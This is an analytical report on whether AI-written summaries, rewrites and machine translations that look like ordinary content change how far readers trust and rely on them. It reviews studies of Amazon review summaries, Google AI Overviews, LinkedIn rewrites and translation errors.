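# Does it matter for reliance if AI summaries, rewrites and translations look like ordinary content?

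## What AI-transformed content is and what it means to rely on it

AI-transformed content is text that an AI model makes by summarising, rewriting or translating an existing text. AI-generated content is text that a model writes from a short instruction or a topic. The same software can produce both, and they can look identical. Unlike generated text, a transformed text has an original that it can misrepresent.

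An early example comes from Amazon's AI-written summaries of customer reviews. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) reported that one summary described an inversion table, a frame that tips the user upside down to ease back pain, as a desk. The summary of the product, sold by the fitness company Teeter, praised its "sturdiness, adjustability and pain relief". Most shoppers would notice that mistake. Sellers also complained that summaries presented a handful of negative remarks as a consistent theme, which shoppers would have more trouble noticing. Each sentence of such a summary may match a real review even though the whole misrepresents what buyers think, and only someone who reads the reviews can tell.

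A transformed text can be false about the world, as any text can, and it can also be unfaithful to its source. A faithful summary of a false article is still false. In translation, fluency is how natural the result reads, and adequacy is how faithfully it carries the meaning of the source. A reader who does not know the source language can judge only the fluency. Generated text has no original to consult, so a reader who doubts it has to check it elsewhere.

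### Between human and AI writing

The presence of a source text is one of several criteria researchers have used to classify AI content. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) list others in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*: who wrote and who edited, how much the text changed, and how much the human contributed. They prefer a four-stage spectrum rather than a strict division, and they developed it for social media posts.

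Suppose someone wants to post about a product launch. At stage 1, she asks a model for ideas or an outline and writes the post herself. At stage 2, AI-alteration, she writes a draft and the model changes only its form (grammar, phrasing, tone and fit to the platform). At stage 3, most of the post is still hers, but the model has added an idea or a line that she neither supplied nor verified. At stage 4, she types a topic and the model writes the post. A post with no AI involvement is outside the spectrum. The boundaries between stages are gradual, and no fixed amount of change marks the end of stage 2.

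The spectrum does not cover summaries and translations, so placing them on it takes some judgement. A translation replaces nearly every word but aims to keep all of the meaning, so by intention it belongs in stage 2. A bad translation adds something the post's author never wrote, which in effect makes it stage 3. A summary leaves things out by design, and the choice of what to leave out changes the content even if the model invents nothing, so it probably fits best between stages 2 and 3. Summaries fit less well than translations because the spectrum tracks what a model adds, and a summary can mislead purely through what it omits or overemphasises.

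Who asked for the change also matters. In the cases Joos and colleagues study, the author requests the alteration and can read the result before posting it. A platform summarises or translates text after publication, and the original writers may never see the result. If they don't, nobody who knows what the text was supposed to mean has checked it. The lack of such a check may matter more to a reader deciding how far to rely on the result than the number of changed words.

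### Three deployed examples

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above the other results on its search page, under the heading "AI Overview". Google's Gemini models write them from several web pages and attach links to those pages. PPC Land contrasts them with Google's older featured snippets, which copy a passage word for word from a single page. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024, after a year as an opt-in experiment. Pichai (2026) reports in *I/O 2026* that it had over 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

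An Overview is a borderline case. It resembles generated text because the reader types a short query, but it counts as transformed content because the model works from retrieved pages and can misrepresent them. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%.

Xu and colleagues also write that many users may not realise a machine wrote the answer. This is conjecture, because they measured Overviews and not the people reading them. The Overview's heading does include "AI". Google warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that Overviews "can and will make mistakes", and recommends clicking through to the links, but few searchers are likely to be reading that page when they search. According to the same page, users cannot turn the feature off, though they can select a "Web" filter after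 a search to see only links.

The review summary in the desk example is Amazon's "Customers say", a short paragraph introduced in 2023 that appears at the top of a product's reviews. Amazon builds it from the reviews of verified purchasers and includes a point only when several customers share it. Below the paragraph, shoppers can click on a feature, such as picture quality, to see how many reviews mention it and read snippets from them. The heading credits the customers, and a disclosure appears at the end. An early CBS News report quoted the disclosure as "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews". *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "Generated from the text of customer reviews", which still identifies the source but no longer mentions AI.

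The third example is automatic translation of posts. Social networks including Instagram, TikTok and X have built-in machine translation, as *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) notes. Readers on X used to have to request a translation. Outlook Business' *X Launches Auto Post Translation Feature* described the change to automatic translation, and Social Media Today reported that X extended it to all users worldwide in April 2026. The translations come from Grok, xAI's AI model. According to VOI, the translation replaces the original text, a small line above the post names the original language, and readers have to tap "Show original" to see what the author wrote. Users can turn automatic translation off in the settings.

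Google puts the original behind a link, Amazon leaves it further down the same page, and X hides it until the reader asks for it. Format resemblance and visual indistinguishability are different properties. Format resemblance is how closely AI text copies the layout, typeface and position of the content around it. Visual indistinguishability means that nothing in a text's look or style shows the reader that AI produced or changed it. A translated post on X has high format resemblance because it sits exactly where the original would have been, but the small line above it distinguishes it from an ordinary post.

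### Trust, reliance and discernment

Stated trust is how credible or trustworthy readers say a text is. Readers rely on a text when they change a judgement because of it, act on it, or skip checking the original. The distinction comes from Lee and See, whose work on automation defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) applies it to people who ask AI about their health, and adds that people's confidence in their own judgement can change independently of both.

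People can rely on a system more than they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may have to rely on a system she does not trust much. A reader who meets a post in a language she cannot read is in roughly that position, whatever she thinks of machine translation. Shoppers studied by Wang and colleagues rated customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, yet the summary sometimes changed their opinions more. The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance", which a survey about trust alone would have missed.

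Reliance is hard to measure because people can agree with a text without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about experiments in which people accept or reject an AI answer. A shopper who likes a camera after reading a summary that praises it may have liked the camera already. Researchers usually address this by asking for a judgement before the AI text appears and again afterwards; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step design. This approach works better for product summaries than for translations, where the reader starts with no idea of what the original says. For translations, whether the reader opens the original may be a better measure.

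Over-reliance is acting on a text when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting a text that is right. To avoid both, readers need to be able to tell accurate text from inaccurate text. Discernment measures this ability as the difference between how much readers believe accurate text and how much they believe inaccurate text. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* explains why researchers moved to a difference score. An intervention against misinformation can lower the credibility of all information, which would look like a success in a study that measured only the false items.

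In an invented example, readers rate the trustworthiness of summaries from 1 to 7. Half of the summaries are accurate and half contain an error. Label A lowers ratings of both kinds by one point. Label B lowers ratings of the inaccurate summaries by two points and doesn't change ratings of the accurate ones.

| Invented figures | Accurate summaries | Inaccurate summaries | Average trust | Discernment |
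|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.75 | 1.5 |
| Label A | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Label B | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

Label A has made readers warier of all summaries but no better at spotting errors, while label B has more than doubled the gap in trust between good and bad summaries. A study that reported only average trust would find the two labels equally strong.

Label A may still be useful. If readers act on any summary they rate at 4 or above, those without a label act on both accurate and inaccurate summaries, while those with label A act only on accurate ones. The label then eliminates over-reliance without improving discernment. But if readers act only on summaries they rate at 5 or above, those without a label already act only on the accurate ones, and label A stops them from acting on any. Whether a general drop in trust helps or harms therefore depends on the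 rating at which people act, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

The two quantities differ in research on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pools 303 effect sizes from about 194,000 participants. Readers rated true news as far more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at doubting false news than at believing true news, but this tilt towards scepticism was smaller, at 0.32. Those participants were judging accuracy because researchers had asked them to, and fact-checkers had already caught the false items. A summary that gets one detail of its source wrong gives readers much less evidence of the error, so discernment is probably weaker there.

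### Origin, disclosure and appearance

The question of whether it matters that AI text looks like ordinary content contains three separate questions, and studies often merge them.

One question is whether it matters that AI wrote or changed a text when nobody has told the reader. Answering it requires comparing real AI text with real human text, both unlabeled. Joos and colleagues did this with LinkedIn posts and found no detectable difference in how much readers trusted the two kinds.

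Another question is whether disclosing AI use makes a difference. A test of this should keep the text the same and change only the notice. Joos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which readers placed less trust in Airbnb host profiles that had an AI label, even though humans had written all the profiles. The properties of AI writing therefore can't explain the result.

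The remaining question is whether a text's typeface, its position and the box around it affect how much readers rely on it. To find out, a researcher has to vary the layout while keeping the wording and the notice the same.

Experiments can easily change two of the three factors (origin, disclosure and appearance) at once. Comparing a labelled AI summary with an unlabelled human one varies both origin and disclosure. Adding a coloured box with an AI icon in the corner varies both disclosure and appearance, so if readers grow more careful, the cause could be the icon or the colour. Joos and colleagues advise separating origin from disclosure, and appearance should be separated too. Their own result covers only origin, so it doesn't show what effect a label would have. They also collected ratings, which don't show what readers would do.

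Leaving AI-transformed text unmarked could increase reliance on it in at least three ways, though the evidence for each is indirect. The simplest is that readers have no cue to doubt the text, and so no reason to allow for the mistakes that software makes. Participants in the LinkedIn study tended to assume a human author when they were unsure, and in an ordinary feed nobody asks readers to consider whether software rewrote a post.

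Readers may also trust the text more because of what surrounds it on the page. A paragraph headed "Customers say" appears above reviews by people who bought the product, and shoppers may extend some of their trust in those people to the paragraph. The nearest evidence comes from *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, an experiment in which badges showing source credibility led participants to believe true claims more and false claims less. But the effects were small, and a badge is a much more explicit signal than nearby text.

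When AI-transformed text is unmarked, nothing prompts readers to check the original. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats over-reliance as partly a matter of whether people check. It cites work by Kim and colleagues in which people who had access to AI while answering medical questions checked facts significantly less and did worse. Those people knew they were using AI. A label would therefore not necessarily solve the problem, because readers can know that a machine wrote a summary and still not open the original.

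## Testing whether readers notice AI rewrites and summaries

Labelling AI rewrites and summaries would matter much less if readers could spot them unaided. Most tests suggest that readers can't do this reliably. But some of the headline percentages don't show how readers responded, and in two of the studies readers seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Trust in altered LinkedIn posts

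The LinkedIn experiment that Joos and colleagues published in November 2026 is the most direct test of light rewriting. They took six real posts from before 2020, when no consumer chatbot could have helped to write them. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's much smaller Gemma3:4b, altered each post using four prompts:

- refine the post
- refine it to fit LinkedIn
- refine it to fit LinkedIn, but without sounding like AI
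- refine it to fit LinkedIn and insert one idea that the post did not contain

The study used 48 altered posts and six originals. Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts on a page that imitated a LinkedIn feed, with no labels or author names. They rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy each post was and how transparent it was, meaning how clearly it showed what its information was based on. After the ratings, the researchers asked whether a human had written each post without AI. The introduction had not mentioned AI, so participants had little reason to think about it while rating.

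The researchers had predicted that altered posts would score higher, because AI tends to make writing clearer. The altered posts scored 0.016 points higher on trustworthiness (95% confidence interval -0.093 to 0.125) and 0.013 points higher on transparency. For these posts, an average effect on trust of much more than an eighth of a point in either direction is therefore unlikely. But six posts are a small sample of what people put on LinkedIn, and which post a participant saw explained about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, compared with 0.08% for whether AI had altered it.

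Scores also differed between prompts, which the average doesn't show. Posts from the extra-idea prompt scored 0.233 points higher on trustworthiness and 0.242 points higher on transparency than posts from plain refinement. This looks alarming, because readers apparently found these posts more open about their basis even though the model had made up the extra idea and the author had never checked it.

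It's doubtful that the invented idea caused the increase. The prompt that only asked the model to adapt the post to LinkedIn raised trustworthiness by 0.196 points over plain refinement, which leaves about 0.04 points for everything the extra-idea prompt added. The extra-idea prompt also more than doubled the length of the posts on average, while plain refinement lengthened them by 4%. The increase is also measured against plainly refined posts, which scored slightly below the human originals. Compared with the originals, the extra-idea prompt significantly raised trust only when Claude carried it out (by 0.249 points, p = 0.012). With Gemma, trust was slightly lower than for the originals. The researchers made sixteen comparisons of this kind, so one might well reach significance by chance.

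A safer interpretation is that readers didn't penalise the post for its invented idea. They had no original to compare it with, so they couldn't tell which idea was new. On the four-stage spectrum, a rewrite can move from changing the form to adding content without losing readers' trust.

### What "near chance" hides

Participants correctly judged who had written the posts 49.1% of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance.

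| | Called AI | Called human | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered posts | 276 (43.0%) | 275 (42.8%) | 91 (14.2%) | 642 |
| Human posts | 48 (22.4%) | 144 (67.3%) | 22 (10.3%) | 214 |

Three quarters of the posts were altered, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 75% and answering "human" every time would have scored 25%. Guessing would therefore not necessarily produce a score of 49.1%. That score depends on how often people are inclined to say "AI", and it counts every "don't know" as a mistake.

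Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well people can tell two things apart from which answer they lean towards. Suppose that every post gives the reader some impression of having come from AI. Altered posts give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap a lot. The reader says "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

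*d′* = z(share of altered posts called AI) − z(share of human posts called AI)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If "don't know" counts as "not AI", *d′* is z(0.430) − z(0.224) = −0.18 + 0.76, about 0.58. Zero would mean that readers couldn't tell the posts apart. Treating all 856 judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.79. The true interval is probably a bit wider, because each reader contributed four judgements. Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises *d′* to about 0.68.

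So readers could tell altered posts from human ones, but only weakly. A reader with a *d′* of 0.58 who saw one of each side by side would pick out the altered one about 66% of the time.

The threshold explains why this signal barely shows up in the overall accuracy. It is usually measured as the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, which here is 0.47. Zero means no lean either way, and a positive value means a lean towards "human". Readers labelled altered posts "human" about as often as "AI", but they labelled human posts "human" three times as often as "AI". This default hurt accuracy because most posts in the experiment were altered, but participants didn't know the proportions. It might be sensible in a feed where few posts are altered.

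The distinction matters for efforts to make readers more alert. A general reminder that AI may have rewritten some posts could lower the threshold, so that readers would catch more altered posts but also suspect more human ones, much as with label A in the invented example.

How easily readers notice AI writing depends on the model and prompt. Readers called 52.8% of posts AI when Claude had added an idea, but only 32.1% when Gemma had done a plain refinement. With the same 22.4% rate for human posts, *d′* is about 0.83 for the Claude posts and 0.29 for the Gemma posts. Asking the models not to sound like AI didn't make their posts harder to notice. Readers called 44.6% of those posts AI, compared with 38.7% after plain refinement.

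### Summaries that seem more human than the originals

A rewrite usually keeps some of the author's wording, while a summary may keep almost none, so summaries might be easier to spot. In *LLM or Human?* (January 2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues tested 69 readers who knew machine learning, most of them with doctorates. The readers saw abstracts of machine learning papers in three versions: the authors' own, an edit of it by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta), and an abstract that the same model wrote from the rest of the paper. The researchers call this last version "LLM-generated", but the model was summarising an existing paper, so it counts as transformed content in this report.

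Roughly half of the readers had to guess which version they were reading. They got 35 of 98 guesses right, or 36%, compared with 33% expected by chance. They mistook the model's summary for a human-written abstract 20 times out of 33, but correctly identified the human-written abstracts only 14 times out of 32. They guessed that there was some AI involvement in 53% of the AI versions and 56% of the human ones. This gives a *d′*, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, of about zero, although 98 guesses are too few to rule out a slight ability to do so.

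Neither actual nor believed origin had a detectable effect on trust among these readers. On a scale from -2 to 2, trust averaged 0.51 for the model's summaries, 0.38 for the authors' abstracts and 0.28 for the edited abstracts, and none differed significantly from neutral. Grouped by what readers believed, the same ratings averaged 0.44 for supposed AI summaries, 0.32 for supposed human abstracts and 0.19 for supposed edits, again without significant differences. Only 33 people guessed the origin, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

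Readers rated abstracts they believed were human-written as engaging and concise, but these qualities may be why they believed a human wrote them. Akpinar and colleagues also report that readers preferred the AI-edited abstracts overall. That preference came from the half of participants who knew each version's origin, while participants who had to guess had no significant preference.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, requires a plain-language summary with each review. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a blinded trial in which ChatGPT-4o wrote new summaries from the abstracts of 18 reviews. These and the 18 published summaries had identical formatting, so that only the writing could reveal which were AI-written. Thirteen assessors completed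 144 assessments.

| | Right guess | Wrong guess | No guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT summaries | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| Human summaries | 38% | 42% | 20% |

The researchers conclude that assessors struggled to tell who wrote what. But since a wrong guess about a human summary means calling it AI, assessors called 42% of the human summaries AI and only 20% of ChatGPT's. The same calculation as before gives a *d′* of about -0.63, which is as far from zero as in the LinkedIn experiment but in the wrong direction. Assessors who couldn't perceive any difference should have scored near zero.

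A plausible explanation is that the assessors expected AI to write badly. They gave ChatGPT's summaries a median of 10 out of 10 for readability, against 8 for the human ones. However, two assessors, both co-authors of the paper, made half of the assessments, so the reversal could largely be due to their habits.

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) found the same thing with many more readers, which makes the finding more convincing. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists for a short summary that non-specialists can follow, and Markowitz had GPT-4 write its own versions from the abstracts. In one experiment, 274 people each read three summaries and rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that a human had written each. GPT-4's summaries scored higher, averaging 4.80 against 4.29 for the scientists' own. In a second experiment, with 250 people and four times as many pairs of summaries,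 the averages were 4.58 for GPT-4's summaries and 4.27 for the scientists'.

The effect on trust was less consistent. In the first experiment, readers considered the scientist behind a GPT-4 summary more trustworthy (4.70 against 4.42). In the second, the difference was smaller (4.71 against 4.64) and no longer significant. Markowitz had chosen pairs in which GPT-4 used far more common words than the scientists, and the second experiment used twenty pairs instead of five, so it included less extreme ones. Simple wording therefore probably accounts for much of the gain in trust, which would be smaller for a typical pair.

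Readers of GPT-4's versions were also better at summarising what they had read, scoring 0.92 on average against 0.72, though they didn't do significantly better on a multiple-choice question. These tests measured whether people understood the summary. Markowitz left expert ratings of the AI summaries to future work, so we can't tell from the scores whether readers got an accurate idea of the research.

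Readers are better at spotting AI rewrites when the original is in a very different style. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, Anand, Ghersin and colleagues (2025) showed 61 patients a radiologist's report and GPT-4o's plain-language version of it, without telling them which was which. Patients identified the AI version 74% of the time for a simple case and 62% for a complex one, but they did not trust it significantly less than the original. With only about 30 patients for each case, the study can't exclude a modest drop in trust, but it suggests that people can recognise AI text without becoming warier of it. When clinicians checked 250 such AI summaries, they found hallucinations (content that the radiologist's report did not support) in 11.6%.

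### Misleading cues and expert readers

Evidence that people look for the wrong signs of AI writing predates ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether dating, job and Airbnb profiles were written by AI. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52% of the time. They tended to attribute grammatical errors and long words to AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. They took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither helped to tell the two apart. Some signs did work. Participants would have been right 58.8% of the time if they had labelled as AI only the profiles that other readers found nonsensical or repetitive.

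Because people shared these mistakes, Jakesch and colleagues could train classifiers to predict which profiles would seem human. They used the classifiers to select AI-written profiles. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written.

More recent work shows that some people have learned better cues. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5. Five people who regularly used models for writing and editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the same batch with very few false alarms,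 giving a *d′* above 3, compared with 0.58 for the LinkedIn readers. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures like a vaguely optimistic ending. They also knew that humans make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, while the other readers believed the opposite. One expert missed nearly all the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new at the time.

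It's unclear how far this skill carries over to transformed content. The models wrote every sentence of these articles from little more than a title and subtitle, whereas a light rewrite leaves fewer traces. Experts may still do better than most readers. In the LinkedIn experiment, detection depended on which model had altered a post, not on how closely the altered post resembled the original. This suggests that readers were noticing the model's style, which frequent users learn to recognise. But the readers in the study of research abstracts had all used language models, and they showed no sign of being able to tell. General familiarity may not be enough without a lot of time spent writing and editing with these tools.

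### Rewrites that change the author's apparent opinion

Readers can fail to notice a rewrite and still be affected by it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write a paragraph on each of three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposition, their bullet points or their full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs and their writers, with no mention of AI.

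On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. It also made them seem better educated and richer. AI help distorted readers' impressions about half as much when the model started from a full paragraph as when it started from a numerical rating or bullet points. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points with a numerical rating and 10.2 with bullet points, compared with 6.0 when the model was told to "improve" a paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" one.

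The AI version could be closer to what the writer really thinks, since Röttger and colleagues measure distortion against the impression given by the writer's own paragraph, and people don't always express themselves well. Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. But they also said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, and in a follow-up with 669 writers, warning people about such distortions did not make them edit more. Letting authors read a rewrite before posting it is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

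The distortions were also associated with changes in readers' behaviour. In one follow-up, 802 readers received 20p a round and decided how much to pass to the author of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the amount would triple and that the author could return some of it, so passing on more money showed more trust. Readers gave 1.56p more to authors with AI help than to those without it. The difference was 0.58p where AI had changed readers' impressions a little, and 2.49p where it had changed them a lot. In another follow-up with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs were more persuasive than human ones only where the distortion was large.

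This seems to conflict with the LinkedIn experiment, where altering posts had no average effect on trust, but the texts were different. AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, and a professional's LinkedIn post may have less room for improvement. The paragraphs in the money game also came from the main study, where many of the AI versions had started from a rating or bullet points. For light rewriting, 0.58p is probably the better estimate.

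### How asking about AI changes the result

All the detection rates above come from people whom researchers had asked to think about AI. Joos and colleagues therefore consider theirs a likely upper bound on what readers would notice in a real feed. Asking people to judge whether AI was involved can also change how they read. In the study of research abstracts, participants who had to guess an abstract's origin looked for stylistic giveaways, while those who knew it paid more attention to whether the abstract gave evidence for its claims.

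Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured how mentioning AI affects readers' impressions of a sender. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job application, and to rate the sender. ChatGPT had written all of the emails. Participants who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as favourably as those who believed that the sender had written every word (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, not significant). Telling people only that the email might have come from AI lowered their impression by 0.51 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. Participants who were told nothing rated the sender this favourably even though 46% of all participants had used AI to write or edit a message of their own in the previous two weeks.

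Outside experiments, readers sometimes say, without being asked, that they suspect AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% suggested AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. These figures don't measure how often readers detect AI writing, because nobody knows how many of the books AI wrote, and readers may not mention their suspicions in a review. Some reviewers also seemed to use "AI-generated" just to mean "generic".

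## Testing whether readers notice faulty machine translation

Someone who doubts a summary can compare it with the original, but most readers of a machine translation can't because they don't know the original language. A translation can also read naturally and make sense in context but still be wrong.

The test sentences in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) include a clear example of each kind of error. In one, a Spanish sentence about looking at children's books became "I looked at the children's bros in the library room." Xiao and colleagues class this as a fluency error, although "bros" also changes the meaning. An English speaker who knows no Spanish can tell from the odd wording that "bros" is wrong and will probably guess "books".

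Another sentence, "Había varias pantallas chicas", means "There were several small screens." "Chicas" can mean "small" or "girls", and the translation was "There were several girls in glasses." This is an adequacy error. The English is flawless and describes a plausible scene in a museum, so only someone who reads Spanish can tell that the original was about screens.

### Trust after clumsy and misleading translations

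*Fluency Over Adequacy*, a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), found that clumsy wording reduced trust in a translation system more than unfaithful meaning did. 89 US adults read machine translations of five news passages, presented as the work of one system. After each one, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their ratings. All but the fourth machine translation were good. For the fourth, 29 readers saw a good translation, 32 a disfluent one and 28 a misleading one, which read well but led readers to a different meaning from the original's.

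Trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation. The misleading translation lowered average trust by only 0.21 points, which wasn't significantly different from the change in the control group. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to do the most damage. In earlier research on face recognition, people lost more trust in a system when they accepted a wrong suggestion and then learned it was wrong than when they had rejected it.

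Readers' trust in the misleading translation didn't fall after they saw a correct human translation in their own language: it was 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards. The analysis included only readers who had just answered a comprehension question in line with the wrong meaning. They may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed, and the researchers didn't check whether they had understood the human one.

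The study used only one passage for each kind of error, and the disfluent passage was also hard to understand. Half of the readers who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the one about that passage wrong, so they had good reason to trust it less. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't compare the disfluent and misleading groups directly. Their figures imply a gap of about one point, or a little over two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the two passages had different effects but weak evidence about other passages. Trust also recovered from the disfluent passage as soon as readers saw another good translation.

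### The museum experiment

Martindale and Carpuat measured only stated trust, but Xiao and colleagues also measured what people did with a translation. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., they asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. Visitors read four messages from her, each in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, they marked the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the place she described, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

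The first and last translations were correct for everyone, and the second and third contained errors. Some visitors saw fluency errors, some saw adequacy errors that didn't affect the choice of picture, and some saw adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong picture. Whether a mistranslation misled people could depend on the pictures. For example, "There were several girls in glasses" did no harm when the correct picture showed screens featuring women in glasses, but it misled people when the correct picture showed a display of framed screens and the other showed a girl in glasses.

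| Visitors' Spanish | Number | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misleading errors reduced correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

In these columns, "noticed" means that visitors showed discernment by rating faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones. Bilingual visitors, meaning those with high proficiency, could tell good translations from bad ones and chose the right picture with both. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the clumsy translations but showed no detectable discernment for the fluent, unfaithful ones. The results for this group, by far the largest, suggest that knowing a little of a language doesn't protect readers much against fluent mistranslations.

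In the researchers' statistical model, the misleading errors cut visitors' odds of choosing correctly to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation. A visitor who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about half the time. Visitors' confidence didn't change significantly with the type of error, so they had little sense of when a translation had misled them.

Visitors with no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, which is surprising because English speakers had caught these when the researchers tested the sentences beforehand. Those testers were judging how natural the English was, whereas the visitors were judging a translation and may have assumed that odd English reflected odd Spanish. The study could also have missed a real ability to notice fluency errors, because only about 21 of the 63 visitors were shown them if the groups were equal in size.

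This experiment is relevant to labelling mainly because everyone knew they were reading a translation. The Spanish was next to the English, and the researchers asked people to judge the translation's quality, which is a much stronger prompt to check the text than any ordinary label. Most visitors still couldn't tell when a fluent translation was wrong. Readers can therefore know that a text is machine-translated and still over-rely on it.

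Xiao and colleagues attribute this over-reliance to a lack of alternatives. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices, but they relied on the translation anyway because they had no good way to assess it. This explanation is plausible, but the task itself partly created the lack of alternatives by making visitors choose one of the two pictures. Someone who doubts a translation on social media can ignore it.

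Visitors who chose the wrong picture because of an error learned immediately that it was wrong. They were more likely than other visitors to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those who weren't proficient in Spanish. At the end, the researchers asked everyone to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the translator again. The average was 2.90 among visitors who had seen misleading errors and 3.00 among those who had seen harmless adequacy errors.

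The researchers conclude that experiencing the consequences of an error can lead people to reconsider relying on the system in future. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference is a tenth of a point, each average has a reported standard error of about 0.2, and people's stated willingness may not predict what they do. Visitors who had seen fluency errors were just as reluctant, with an average of 2.81, although those errors weren't designed to make them answer incorrectly. As in the 2018 pilot, clumsy wording hurt the system's reputation at least as much as a mistake that misled people.

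It's unclear whether people would notice faulty translations more or less often outside the museum. Visitors who volunteer for a language study may read translations more carefully than most people do. Half the translations they saw were also faulty, whereas only about 1% of the machine-translated segments were fluent but misleading in the 2016 translation competition that Martindale and Carpuat took their passages from. People who rarely see such errors have less reason to look for them. But a real post usually comes with more context than a single sentence, and context sometimes exposes a mistake.

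### Unnoticed errors in conversations about jobs and housing

Conversation should make errors easier to catch, because a strange reply can reveal that something has gone wrong. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 text conversations in which pairs of people role-played a tenant asking a landlord for repairs, a cleaner and a client discussing safety at work, or a parent interviewing a nanny. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. A bot translated each message with Google Translate, and participants saw only the translations of their partner's messages. They flagged anything confusing with an emoji. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them and showed them the conversation with the original messages.

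Of the 628 turns in these conversations, 236 (38%) either caused some miscommunication or contained a translation that a bilingual participant later corrected. Participants noticed many of these problems. The misunderstandings they missed came mostly from translations that made sense in context.

In the most serious case, a parent wrote that one of her children had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. The person playing the nanny understood from the Igbo translation that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle them. The parent took this as reassurance about the allergy. At the start of his interview he said he had understood everything, and he discovered the mistake only when he saw the transcript.

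Clumsy translations could also mislead readers without anyone noticing. An Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, and the bot translated this as "I have a night time." The partner took this to mean that nights suited him and carried on. Readers can usually work out what "children's bros" means, but this partner guessed wrong and felt he had understood. Noticing a fluency error therefore helps only if the reader can find the right meaning or is willing to ask.

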